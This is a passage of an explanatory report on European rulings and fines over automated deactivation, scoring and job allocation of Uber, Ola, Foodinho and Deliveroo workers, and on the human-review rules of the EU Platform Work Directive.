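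In Metikoš's account of the ruling, Uber and Ola could protect their trade secrets sufficiently while giving partial information about their algorithms. They lost because they had withheld everything. This account is more exact than that of Worker Info Exchange, which presents the ruling as the end of the trade-secrets argument, or Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), which summarises it in similar terms. The ruling leaves open how much detail about a fraud rule a platform may withhold, and a later dispute would most likely be about this.

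### Prices, job matching, ratings and fraud scores

The two data-access judgments covered routine decisions about drivers' work as well as deactivation. The six Uber drivers asked how "batched matching" paired them with passengers, how "upfront pricing" set fares, and how Uber calculated their average ratings. The three Ola drivers asked about the company's "fraud probability score", the "earning profile" it kept on each of them, and how it allocated rides.

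A single fare hardly meets Article 22's significance test, and in 2021 the District Court had not regarded the effect of Uber's dispatch system as significant. The Court of Appeal instead considered the cumulative effect of Uber's pricing system. The system applies to every passenger a driver carries, so it makes "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", which together determine the driver's income.

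This reasoning is persuasive, because the importance of a wage can't be judged from one minute's pay. It would also apply to almost any system that repeatedly sets pay or distributes work. Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, listed five processes that the court had recognised as automated decisions under Article 22: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores, and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud.

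Such a finding does not mean that an employee must approve every fare, since the contract exception may well cover automatic pricing. The drivers had asked for information, and the court ordered Uber to explain how it used personal data and profiling to set prices and allocate work. Ola had to explain how it used earning profiles and fraud scores, and both companies had to disclose the profiles and performance tags they held on drivers.

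According to Worker Info Exchange, Ola used drivers' fraud scores in automated decisions about jobs and fares. A high score could therefore reduce a driver's income without a deactivation that a human could review.

In the Uber case, WageIndicator reports, the court also held that a PDF is not a "structured, common, and machine-readable form". It gave Uber one month to comply or face a penalty. A driver can read a PDF, but the format makes it awkward for a union to combine the records of hundreds of drivers and look for patterns in pay. The court also rejected Ola's argument that the drivers were abusing their rights because a union and a campaign group backed their requests. If Ola had won on this point, each driver would have had to face the company's lawyers more or less alone.

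### The penalties of October 2023

Uber responded to the deactivation ruling by giving the drivers more information about its human review. But it gave two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal, no meaningful information about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the software. The two drivers went back to the District Court, which ruled on 5 October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply, and they won penalties.

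Uber owed the two drivers €584,000 in penalties, equal to 146 days at €4,000 a day, and the sum would keep growing at that rate until it complied. The court refused to suspend or cap the penalties, which it thought could give Uber enough incentive to obey. The fullest account is the union's own, ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, though Eurofound's record confirms the amounts.

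Uber again argued that it needed to protect its security and trade secrets. According to Personnel Today, it also said that "very specific circumstances" had led it to flag the accounts and that human teams had reviewed the decisions. In effect, Uber was again disputing that the decisions were automated, a point it had lost in April. Judge R.A. Dudok van Heel rejected this. She also wrote that Uber may have been "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving insight into its business model, but the ruling did not depend on that.

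Uber's answer failed, although it was logical for a company that believed its employees had made the decision to explain what they had done. The Court of Appeal had already found insufficient evidence that the employees had influenced the result, so a longer description of their work could not tell the drivers why they had lost their accounts. The drivers needed to know what the software had detected and how much that had counted in the decision.

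A third driver lost in October because the court found that Uber had sufficiently explained the deactivation, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). This driver was presumably one of the three who won in April, since the interviewed driver had won no order that Uber could disobey. The October ruling suggests that Uber could explain at least one fraud decision to a court's satisfaction without giving up its anti-fraud system.

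### What the drivers gained

The drivers mostly won information, or a right to it. The six drivers in the Uber data-access case and the three Ola drivers won orders for data and explanations that the companies had refused them. Of the four drivers in the deactivation case, the one who had been interviewed lost. By October 2023, more than three years after Uber's email about the police, one of the other three had received a sufficient explanation and two were still waiting for one.

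Two drivers also won a claim to a large sum in penalty payments. The amount depends on how long Uber disobeyed a court order, not on what the drivers would have earned from driving. They would have received no penalty payments if Uber had explained itself promptly in April.

Only the default judgment ordered Uber to reopen anyone's account. In the deactivation case, the Court of Appeal found that Uber had broken Article 22 three times, but the drivers had sued for information, and the court's orders dealt with information. The court did not have to decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. With a proper explanation, they could begin to dispute that accusation, but doing so would require another procedure and more expense.

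The judgments also bound the companies only towards the drivers who had sued. Another driver whose account Uber later closed could cite them, but would have to start again with a request for data. Changing the process for all drivers was up to the regulator. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the regulator fined Uber €825 million in August 2026.

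## Why did the Dutch regulator fine Uber €825 million in 2026?

The AP fined Uber €824,990,000 because software had cut drivers off from their work before anyone looked at their cases. It made the decision on 17 August 2026 and confirmed it on 21 August, the day Sterling reported it. The decision covers Uber's treatment of drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022, not just the drivers who sued in Amsterdam. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring Facebook users' data to the United States.

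### What the AP condemned

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, worked on the case with the AP. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in three kinds of decision:

1. temporary suspension on suspicion of fraud
2. temporary suspension for low customer ratings
3. permanent deactivation for low customer ratings

The AP also found that Uber had not properly informed drivers about these automated decisions, which is a separate infringement.

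Uber's systems flagged a driver for suspected fraud when, for example, the driver appeared to have taken a detour to inflate the fare or accepted a trip without intending to complete it. Software can measure a detour, but an employee could ask the driver the reason for it, which may have been a closed road or the passenger's directions. Neither kind of fraud endangers passengers, so safety is a weak argument for blocking the account before an employee reviews the case.

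Uber permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low, as Ravia and Hammer (2026) explain in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*. A low average may reflect bad service, but it may also reflect prejudice or a few malicious passengers, and someone who read the individual complaints might be able to tell which. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) also describes permanent blocks for suspected fraud, but the CNIL lists permanent deactivation only for low ratings. This discrepancy matters because Uber claims that its employees reviewed every permanent deactivation for fraud.

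IO+ links the finding on poor information to Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which set out what a company must tell people about its use of their data. A driver who doesn't know that software suspended her has little reason to demand human intervention. In a survey that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

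Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." By that standard, even a quick and careful human review comes too late if the driver has already been suspended. The AP evidently did not accept that any exception in Article 22 covered Uber's practices, though the CNIL doesn't explain why in its account.

### One complaint, three fines

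The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers and added to the complaint in 2021. PersonalData.IO, the Swiss group that Dehaye founded, says in its press release *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026) that Ben Ali filed the complaint in 2019 with 170 other drivers. The CNIL's date is probably more reliable, since the CNIL received the complaint. The published sources don't show whether Ben Ali lost his own Uber account because of any of the practices that the AP condemned.

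The CNIL forwarded the complaint to the AP as the lead authority for Uber, and the AP began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The CNIL then helped carry out the checks, analyse the evidence and examine the draft decision. The drivers waited about six years for a decision on deactivations, and Uber had ended the practices by then.

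The complaint also concerned the information that Uber gave drivers and its transfers of their data outside the EU. The AP dealt with these matters first, in two earlier decisions:

- On 11 December 2023 it fined Uber €10 million. Uber had not made clear how long it kept drivers' data or which countries outside Europe received them, according to The Brussels Times' *Uber fined €10 million for lack of transparency in the Netherlands*. PPC Land adds that Uber had obstructed drivers' requests for their data.
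- On 22 July 2024 it fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' personal details to the United States without adequate protection, as Corder (2024) reported in *Uber slapped with $324 million fine for sharing drivers' personal details*. Almost every data protection authority in the European Economic Area took part as an authority concerned. The official summary, the EDPB's *Dutch SA imposes a fine of 290 million euro on Uber*, names only seven exceptions.

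The three fines total almost €1.125 billion, but only the latest is for leaving decisions to software. Realtid's Swedish report *Uber får miljardböter för avstängda förare* also attributes a fourth AP fine, of €600,000 in 2018, to the French drivers' complaints. That can't be right, because the AP imposed that fine for the late reporting of a data breach, and did so before the drivers had complained.

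### How large the fine is

The GDPR caps fines for such infringements at 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum fine was about €1.78 billion. The actual fine equals 1.85 per cent of turnover, or 46 per cent of the maximum.

The AP based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, although the infringements ended in 2022. Uber was smaller during the infringements, so the long investigation probably increased the fine. The published summary of the decision doesn't divide the sum between the automated decisions and the poor information, so it is impossible to predict how much would remain if a court upheld only one finding.

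The fine amounts to 72 per cent of the total for all GDPR fines in the European Economic Area in 2025, which PPC Land puts at about €1.15 billion. But the same article cites figures showing that Dutch regulators imposed fines in only 0.03 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023. A platform deciding whether to pay for more reviewers therefore faces a small chance of a very large fine, which would come only after several years.

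### Uber's defence

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes the decision on several grounds. *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The AP agrees that Uber has ended these policies. Ending them could be a reason for a smaller fine, but it doesn't answer the charge that Uber broke the law while they were in force.

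Uber also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It could argue that a short block is not serious enough for Article 22 to apply, but that is hard to assess without figures on how long the suspensions lasted. A driver loses little from an hour offline on a quiet morning but may lose a large part of her week's income if she can't work from Friday to Sunday. Verdier stressed that drivers had lost all their income from Uber "from one moment to the next".

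Uber and the AP disagree most directly about permanent deactivation. The AP found that computers had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated such decisions. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) and Realtid instead report that Uber "no longer" does this, which would imply that it once did. Both outlets relied on Reuters, though, so the flat denial in Sterling's Reuters report is better evidence of Uber's position.

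Uber's last argument is that few drivers were affected. In 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low customer ratings, and a fine of €825 million does look very large compared with that number. Uber had about 120,000 drivers in Europe at the time of the infringements behind the €10 million fine, according to a copy of the AP's announcement, *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*. If that number is roughly right for 2021, Uber deactivated about one driver in a thousand for low ratings that year.

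The figure covers only one year of a period that began in 2018, and it leaves out everyone Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud. That group may be much larger. The AP has not published a count of the drivers affected, so outsiders cannot calculate the fine per driver.

The small number of cases also weakens the best reason for automating Uber's decisions, which is the company's size. At 126 a year, there were only two or three cases a week in the whole of Europe, and one employee could have read the complaints and telephoned each driver. If employees did examine the cases, as Uber claims, the company should be able to produce 126 files showing who looked at them and what they considered.

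### No human, or a human without influence

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its Krakow team had any real influence on permanent deactivations for fraud. The AP's finding on fraud concerns the temporary blocks that came before those deactivations.

Both findings could therefore be true of the same driver, if software suspended her without any human decision and an employee then approved her permanent deactivation without much thought. Uber's statement that it never permanently deactivated drivers for fraud without human review is compatible with the AP's finding, but it does not address the Court of Appeal's doubts about that review.

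The two findings also require different evidence. To show that nobody took part in a suspension, a regulator can check whether the system blocked the account automatically after the flag and whether any employee had opened the file first. Showing that an employee took part but had no influence requires evidence of her working conditions and of how often she overruled the software. The AP concluded that there was no human involvement at all, so it did not have to assess the quality of anyone's work.

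If the decision survives the appeal, it will confirm that even a temporary suspension can breach Article 22. Platforms that suspend workers automatically would then have to have a person review each suspension before it takes effect, or show that one of the article's exceptions applies. This is a substantial demand, because platforms tend to defend such suspensions as provisional measures that a person will review later.

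The fine is much weaker evidence about the quality of review. It doesn't show whether Uber's employees worked carefully on the cases that reached them between 2018 and 2022, or how well the human reviews that Uber now advertises work. Uber may have ended the old practices by giving employees the time and authority to reject a suspension, or by having an employee click "confirm" on whatever the software proposed. The second solution wouldn't satisfy the official guidelines on Article 22, but a regulator would need another investigation to discover it.

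### The appeal and the drivers' claim for damages

Reports from August 2026 differ on whether Uber had already filed its appeal or had only announced it, and Vimal states both. The confusion may arise partly because Dutch procedure normally has a company lodge an objection with the authority before going to court, as Uber did after the €10 million fine. Uber was still contesting that fine and the €290 million fine when the AP announced the third, so a final ruling on the €825 million may take years.

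The appeal could settle whether people took part in the permanent deactivations for low ratings, which is mainly a question of fact. It could also settle whether a brief suspension affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, which would matter to every platform that blocks accounts automatically. IO+ expects guidance on how to distinguish software that flags a case for a person to decide from software whose recommendation a person rubber-stamps. That seems likely only if Uber first persuades the court that employees were involved, because the court would then have to examine what they did. If it agreed with the AP that nobody reviewed the deactivations, it could leave the question open.

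A court could also confirm every infringement and still reduce the fine. PPC Land cites an analysis from May 2026 which found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge. A court in Luxembourg sent a €746 million fine against Amazon back to the regulator.

The fine goes to the Dutch state, so the drivers receive nothing from it. Dehaye told Sterling that PersonalData.IO was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. It was still in preparation in August 2026, and it is unclear whether the claim or the appeal has advanced since.

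The AP's finding would help the drivers argue that Uber broke the law, but they would also have to show what they lost. A suspended driver's loss depends on how long she was offline and what she usually earned in that time. If the suspensions were as brief as Uber says, many of these claims would be small. Drivers whom Uber permanently deactivated for low ratings could have lost far more, but Uber denies that software made the decision in their cases.

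## What did the Italian regulator find at Deliveroo and Foodinho?

Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, €2.6 million in June 2021 and Deliveroo €2.5 million in July 2021, five years before the AP fined Uber €825 million in August 2026. The Garante first looked at how the food delivery platforms decided who could book the best working hours, which attracts less attention than deactivation. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million over its treatment of more than 35,000 riders, after an inquiry that also covered blocked and deactivated accounts. Because the Garante examined Foodinho twice, its decisions provide rare evidence of what a platform changes after a regulator objects to the lack of human intervention.

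### How Foodinho ranked its riders

Inspectors visited Foodinho on 16 and 17 July 2019. The company had 18,684 registered riders, though fewer than 5,000 made a delivery in any given month. The Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), its decision of 10 June 2021, describes how they obtained work:

1. Foodinho estimated from past orders how many riders it would need in each one-hour slot, and opened that many places in a weekly calendar.
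2. Software gave each rider an "excellence score" between 0 and 100.
3. Riders with higher scores saw the calendar earlier and could book first.
4. In a later round, anyone could book the remaining places, whatever their score.
5. During a slot, an algorithm offered each order to a rider, usually the one closest to the pick-up point.

The score had five parts:

- work in high-demand hours (35 per cent)
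- efficiency, which depended on accepting orders within 30 seconds, not giving them back and checking in on time (35 per cent)
- customers' ratings (15 per cent)
- the number of orders delivered (10 per cent)
- ratings from restaurants and shops (5 per cent)

Riders were formally free to refuse an order, but refusing lowered their score, and a lower score delayed their access to the calendar for booking slots. The Garante treated this as a significant effect on riders because access to slots determined whether they could work at all.

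### A rider with fewer available hours

A rider with little free time could fall behind because of the formula for high-demand hours. According to a Glovo document that the Spanish regulator passed on to the Garante, this part of the score rose in proportion to the number of orders the rider had delivered in high-demand hours over the past 28 days, up to a limit of 60 orders. Sixty orders earned the full 35 points. The hours didn't count if the rider had chosen fewer than five of them in seven days.

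Suppose two riders work equally well, each delivering two orders an hour. One works full time and takes eight high-demand hours a week. She delivers 64 orders in those hours over four weeks and gets all 35 points. Her colleague looks after his children on most evenings and can take only four high-demand hours a week. He delivers 32 orders, which would be worth about 19 points, but he gets none because he is below the five-hour minimum. If both earn 55 of the other 65 points, her score is 90 and his is 55.

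The rider with the higher score can now book the busy hours before the rider with the lower score sees them. If he finds a babysitter for one more evening, there may be no busy slot left for him, so his low score makes it harder to do the work that would raise it. The booking round open to everyone reduced this disadvantage, but Foodinho didn't say how many places it kept for that round. The Garante concluded that the round made no substantial difference to how the system worked.

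Human review of this rider's score would achieve little, because the software calculated it correctly and no customer treated him unfairly. Only someone with the power to change the formula could help him, and that is a task for human oversight.

### What Foodinho said its employees did

Foodinho denied that software alone made these decisions. It said that people had set the parameters of the score and that the company could adjust them to local needs. Employees could also correct a score by hand, for example if a rider complained about a bad rating. Riders could contact customer service by chat or email, or go to a help desk. The company added that even a fully automated score would be lawful, because it needed the score to perform its contracts with riders.

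The Garante replied that decisions are still automated when people set the parameters. This must be right, since people set the parameters of almost all software, and otherwise hardly any decision would count as solely automated. The Garante also pointed out that manual correction after a complaint affected only one of the many kinds of data in the score. For the rider with children, changing the worst possible customer rating to the best could add at most 15 points, less than half the gap between him and his colleague.

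A company that relies on the contract exception must still provide the safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, including human intervention. According to LexBlog, the Garante found that Foodinho had breached this provision.

Foodinho's help channels were also less useful for requesting human intervention than its defence suggested. It had told the inspectors that the chat dealt with problems during a delivery, while riders with questions about their score had to email or visit the desk. Riders had little reason to request intervention, because Foodinho told them in a privacy notice published after the inspection that it made no automated decisions and did not profile them.

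The Garante fined Foodinho and ordered it to change how it handled riders' data and to check that its algorithms for booking and assigning orders did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021).

### Deliveroo's booking system

A court in Bologna had already held, on 31 December 2020, that a similar booking system at Deliveroo was discriminatory. The system gave riders earlier or later access to shifts depending on their past record. Riders who failed to cancel a shift in time lost priority whatever the reason, so they could be penalised for striking or falling ill. According to Nardocci (2021), this was the first Italian court to condemn such a platform for operating in a discriminatory way, and the Garante followed its lead in making equality a central concern.

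The Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021), decision no. 285, followed on 22 July 2021. The Garante found that Deliveroo was not transparent enough about the algorithms it used to assign orders and let riders book shifts, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery companies*. It ordered the company to inform riders properly and to check periodically that its algorithms' results were correct and accurate.

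Periodic checks of this kind are a form of human oversight, and they might have revealed the problem in the Bologna case. An employee who compared absences with strike days would have noticed that the software penalised strikers. But such a check covers many riders at once and may come months after one of them has lost a good shift. Checking a score only for accuracy is also too narrow, because Deliveroo could have recorded every late cancellation correctly and still treated a sick rider unfairly.

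### The message to a dead rider

On 1 October 2022 Sebastian Galassi had a fatal road accident in Florence while making a delivery for Glovo. Two days later his account received a message saying that Glovo had deactivated it because he had not complied with its terms and conditions. His family told the press, and the Garante opened its second inquiry into Foodinho. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) reconstructs these events.

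Foodinho learned of the accident from a news agency on the evening of 2 October. At 9:01 the next morning, a manager told an employee to disable the account, which the company didn't want anyone else to use, and to proceed "as for the others". The software required a reason for every deactivation, but death was not on the list, so the employee chose "other". The system then sent the message automatically.

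Foodinho called this a human error. The Garante rejected that explanation because the company used a system that sent the same message whenever a rider's status changed, whatever the reason. The Garante also inferred from the manager's words that Foodinho had followed the same procedure in similar cases. Foodinho argued that the GDPR did not apply because the rider was dead, but the Garante pointed out that Italian law protects the data of the dead under certain conditions and that its inquiry concerned all riders.

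A person, not software, deactivated the dead rider's account for an understandable reason, but software then sent a message giving a false one. The case matters for human review because living riders got the same message, which did not indicate that they could have the decision changed, even though Foodinho's procedures allowed for that.

### How Foodinho blocked and deactivated accounts

Foodinho described two procedures to the inspectors. If it suspected fraud or another breach, it proceeded as follows:

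1. The company found the case through a user's complaint or through periodic searches of its databases.
2. It emailed the rider about the suspicion and suspended the account.
3. The rider had six days to respond.
4. If he didn't, Foodinho sent what it internally called a "termination letter" and deactivated the account.
5. If he did, its operations team assessed his answer and either reactivated the account or sent the letter.

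The other procedure was a block, which suspended a rider until he fixed a problem, such as having an expired document or carrying too much of the customers' cash. The notice went out automatically. Once the rider had supplied what was missing, an employee checked it and lifted the block by hand.

In 2022 Foodinho blocked 53,861 accounts in Italy and deactivated 6,369, an average of about 148 blocks and 17 deactivations a day. Between January and December, 36,545 riders completed at least one order. There were more blocks than active riders, so Foodinho must have blocked some accounts repeatedly or blocked many that nobody was using.

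A team that wanted to read riders' answers properly could handle seventeen cases a day. On paper, the deactivation procedure was also better than the one Uber described to the Amsterdam court, because it gave every rider a chance to respond before Foodinho closed the account for good. But the rider couldn't work while he waited. The email about the suspicion told him that he had six days to defend himself, but he also received the standard message, which said that the company had deactivated his account for breaking the rules. A rider who believed the standard message might not answer, and Foodinho would then deactivate him for not answering.

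An automatic block for expired documents may be acceptable if an employee can lift it quickly, because a strict rule leaves little for a person to judge. Automatic blocks are harder to accept when the software's information is unreliable. Foodinho began verifying riders with facial recognition in November 2020 and stopped in July 2022, after errors in the app had closed the check before riders could finish it. The system recorded these attempts as failures, which the company said could lead to unjustified blocks. An employee reviewing such a case before the block might have noticed that the rider could not have completed the check.

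Foodinho maintained that it carried out no fully automated processing. It submitted an expert report on human intervention in deactivations, and argued that employees also exercised "significant" supervision over the score because they sometimes increased the number of places in a slot. An employee who adds places lets more riders with low scores work, but has not examined anyone's score and may not know whose scores are wrong.

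The Garante concluded that Foodinho used several fully automated systems that affected how it assigned work, managed riders and ended their contracts. It cited two labour courts that had reached similar conclusions about the company. In a case brought by trade unions in 2023, the court in Palermo found that Foodinho had claimed human intervention but had not proved it. The court added that even if people had been involved, they would only have entered data or started the system, and software would still have made the final decision. In March 2024, the court in Turin held that Foodinho's evaluation of riders' reputations was fully automated. Both cases were about the information Foodinho had to provide under an Italian law on transparency at work, so the courts did not have to decide whether it had wrongly deactivated anyone.

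### What the courts did with the first fine

Foodinho challenged the 2021 decision and at first succeeded, when the court in Milan annulled it in April 2022. According to *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*, a commentary on the later appeal, the court believed the law did not allow it to change the amount of a fine, so it annulled the whole decision.

The Garante appealed directly to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, which overturned the Milan judgment in September 2023. The court also accepted that Foodinho managed its riders' data in its own right, which answered the objection that the Spanish regulator should have handled the case because Glovo's parent company is in Spain. The court sent the case back for a new decision, but Foodinho did not resume the proceedings, and the Garante's 2021 decision became final.

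The Garante won only because Foodinho gave up, so there was no new hearing at which a court could examine whether the company's employees had any real influence on the score.

The Garante's inspectors returned to Foodinho in December 2022, eight months after the Milan court had annulled the Garante's first decision on the company, and made their last visit in July 2023, two months before the Court of Cassation restored it. During these inspections, Foodinho still had to obey the GDPR but was under no valid order to change its system. This affects any comparison between the first decision and the second.

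### Foodinho in 2021 and 2024

| Point | 2021 decision | 2024 decision | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Five parts; refusing orders lowers it | Four parts; refusals no longer count | Partly repaired |
| Human intervention in the score | Staff can correct a disputed rating | Staff can add places to a slot; riders can make a general complaint about ratings | Persisted |
| Information for riders | Notice denies automated decisions | Notices still deny them in 2023 | Persisted |
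| Assessment of risks to riders | None | Completed by February 2024 | Repaired during the inquiry |
| Access to data of riders abroad | Open to ordinary staff | Still possible in 2022; restricted by February 2024 | Repaired during the inquiry |
| Blocking and deactivation | Not examined | Automatic blocks and a misleading standard message | New |
| Facial recognition | Not examined | In use without a valid legal basis | New |
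| Location tracking | Every 15 seconds during deliveries | Also while the app runs in the background | New |

Foodinho also seems to have corrected some formal failings. According to *Foodinho s.r.l*, an entry in Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR fines, the company's breaches in 2021 included keeping incomplete records of its data processing and failing to notify the regulator of its data protection officer. Neither breach was among the charges in the second inquiry.

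Foodinho had changed how it scored riders. They could now cancel a slot up to one minute before it began without a penalty, and according to Foodinho, it no longer counted against them if an order went to someone else. This removed much of the pressure to accept every order within 30 seconds.

For the rider with children, however, the new score may have been no better. The weights differed by city. In Florence, the number of orders delivered counted for 45 per cent, customers' ratings for 33, work in high-demand slots for 17 and failures to show up for 5. Order volume and work at busy times made up 62 per cent of the score, compared with 45 per cent in 2019. The high-demand slots were usually at dinner time on Saturdays and Sundays, when he was least likely to be free.

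The software also rescaled each part of the score to the range of results in the city. If the lowest customer rating among the local riders was 4 and the highest was 5, a rider with 4.2 would get 1 out of 5. A small difference between good riders could therefore move one of them far down the queue. In February 2024, Foodinho proposed dropping this step. The Garante's more basic objection was that customers' feedback can reflect their prejudices and that measures of delivery performance can disadvantage riders because of their age, sex or health.

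The inspectors found little progress on human intervention. Riders could see how many good and bad ratings they had received but not which order each one came from, so they could only make a general complaint. Foodinho's own staff didn't always understand the system either. In July 2023 its representatives could not explain a "rating" that the inspectors had found in the app's data. It was left over from an older version, which gave every rider the same 4.5. This number was harmless, but employees can't correct a figure that does matter if they don't know what it means.

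In October 2023, with the 2021 decision valid again, the Garante formally accused Foodinho of a new breach of Article 22(3), this time covering blocking and deactivation as well as the score. In response, Foodinho promised many improvements. By the end of February 2024 it had completed the missing risk assessments and removed "bad rating" and "many reassignments" from the possible reasons for a block, although it said it had never used either in Italy.

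These improvements mostly concerned documents and settings. Foodinho also drafted new messages for riders whose accounts it blocked or deactivated, including one for use after an accident. But it had written them only in English, and riders were still receiving the old message when the Garante adopted its decision in November 2024, more than two years after Galassi's death. The Garante ordered Foodinho to rewrite that message and banned any further use of riders' facial recognition data.

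## What does the EU Platform Work Directive require?

Under Article 10(5) of the EU Platform Work Directive, published on 11 November 2024, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation and a review, with deadlines. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

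### How the directive came about

According to the directive's recitals, the European Commission first consulted employers' organisations and trade unions, but they did not agree to negotiate rules themselves. The Commission published its own proposal in December 2021. The national governments settled their position in June 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert, they and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on 13 December 2023 and a new one on 8 February 2024. Parliament gave its first-reading approval on 24 April 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The Council adopted the directive on 14 October.

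Employment status caused the most controversy, according to *The Platform Work Directive* (Wray, 2026), a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, courts and labour authorities must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Wray cites researcher Christina Hießl's count of 700 European rulings up to February 2024. Workers were found to be employees in 508 of them and self-employed in 143.

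Most of the rules on algorithmic management also apply to self-employed couriers, because the EU based the directive on its powers over data protection as well as working conditions. The parts on health and safety and on consulting workers' representatives are mainly for employees.

Wray reports that, in the Commission's view, the directive doesn't cover people who work without a registered account of their own, including those who rent someone else's. On that reading, an undocumented courier locked out of a rented account by a selfie check couldn't use the directive to demand a review.

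### Oversight of the whole system

Under Article 10, a platform must have people oversee the effects of its software's decisions. It must also evaluate the decisions at least every two years, including their effects on working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives take part in the evaluation and receive the results, and individual workers and the authorities can request them. If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions have infringed someone's rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, such as changing the software or no longer using it.

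The platform must have enough staff for this work, with the competence, training and authority to do it, including the authority to override automated decisions. It may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing their job. This protection addresses the AP's concern about assessors who are afraid to overrule the software.

According to Wray, a Commission expert group suggested evaluating a representative sample of a delivery app's job offers because nobody could examine every one. The group describes the required oversight as "human-on-the-loop", meaning people monitor the software and intervene when necessary but don't approve each decision.

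An evaluation might show that riders with children, like the Foodinho rider, fall behind in the booking queue. If this amounted to a high risk of discrimination, the company would have to act. But he could wait up to two years for the evaluation, and somebody would have to think to look for the pattern.

If he is self-employed, his representatives also have no right to take part. Wray objects to this gap and says in one passage that they have no right to the results either, but Article 15 lets them obtain the results as far as the protection of personal data is concerned.

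### What changes compared with the GDPR

In the European Union's final text of the directive, Article 10(5) has none of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | The directive |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Any restriction, suspension or termination of an account; for explanation and review, also other significant decisions that software takes or supports |
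| Software may decide alone | If a contract makes it necessary, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents | Never, for restrictions, suspensions and terminations |
| Human involvement | Afterwards, if the person requests it | Before the account closes, and again if the worker requests a review |
| Time limit for answering a request | One month, which the company can extend by two | Two weeks for a review |

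A platform therefore can't defend an automatic deactivation by arguing that its contracts with thousands of couriers make it necessary, or that the courier consented. The recitals also state that platforms should not process workers' data on the basis of consent at all, but Wray notes that no article repeats this, so it may be only a statement of principle. This hardly matters for suspensions, since a person has to decide those in any case.

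The word "supported" in Article 11 may turn out to be as important as the ban. In Amsterdam, the driver whom Uber had interviewed lost the claim to an explanation of the fraud software because a person had taken part in the decision, a gap in the ruling that Metikoš criticised. Under Article 11, such a driver could demand an explanation because the software had at least supported the decision. Platforms also have one less reason to exaggerate their employees' role, because human involvement no longer exempts them from explaining a decision.

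The recitals define "restrict" broadly, as any limitation on a person's ability to work through the account, including access to assignments. If a platform stops offering a driver jobs because of a high fraud score, without telling her, as the drivers' side alleged Ola did, she could argue that it has restricted her account without a human decision. The argument is harder for a rider whose low score only means that he books after others. Some rider always has to book last, and no employee could decide every rider's place separately each week. A court would have to decide when low priority becomes a restriction.

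### Explanation and review

By the end of a worker's first day, the platform must tell her which kinds of decisions its software makes or supports. It must also list the main parameters, their relative importance and the possible grounds for suspending her. The drivers in Amsterdam had to litigate for years to get this kind of information. Wray expects platforms to keep citing trade secrets, because the GDPR's protection for trade secrets still applies.

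When a decision goes against her, Article 11 provides for several steps:

1. The platform gives her written reasons, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect. This applies to suspensions, terminations, refusals to pay and other serious decisions.
2. She can obtain an oral or written explanation and discuss the facts with a contact person.
3. She can ask the platform to review the decision, and under national law a representative may do so for her. The platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request.
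4. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must rectify it or, where that isn't possible, offer adequate compensation. It must also prevent similar decisions in future.

The directive's recitals include "the lack of a decision" among the things a worker can ask about. Wray gives the example of shadow-banning, where an account stays open but the app offers the worker no jobs. The worker has nothing to appeal against but could still ask for an explanation.

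The contact person must have the competence, training and authority to "discuss and to clarify" the decision, which isn't the same as authority to reverse it. In national governments' last comments on the wording in June 2024, published in the Council of the EU's *Directive on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024), Sweden proposed deleting the word "human" before "contact person" in one recital, to match the article. The word stayed in the recital, though Article 11 doesn't contain it. The difference is probably harmless, because a chatbot could hardly have the training and authority that Article 11 requires.

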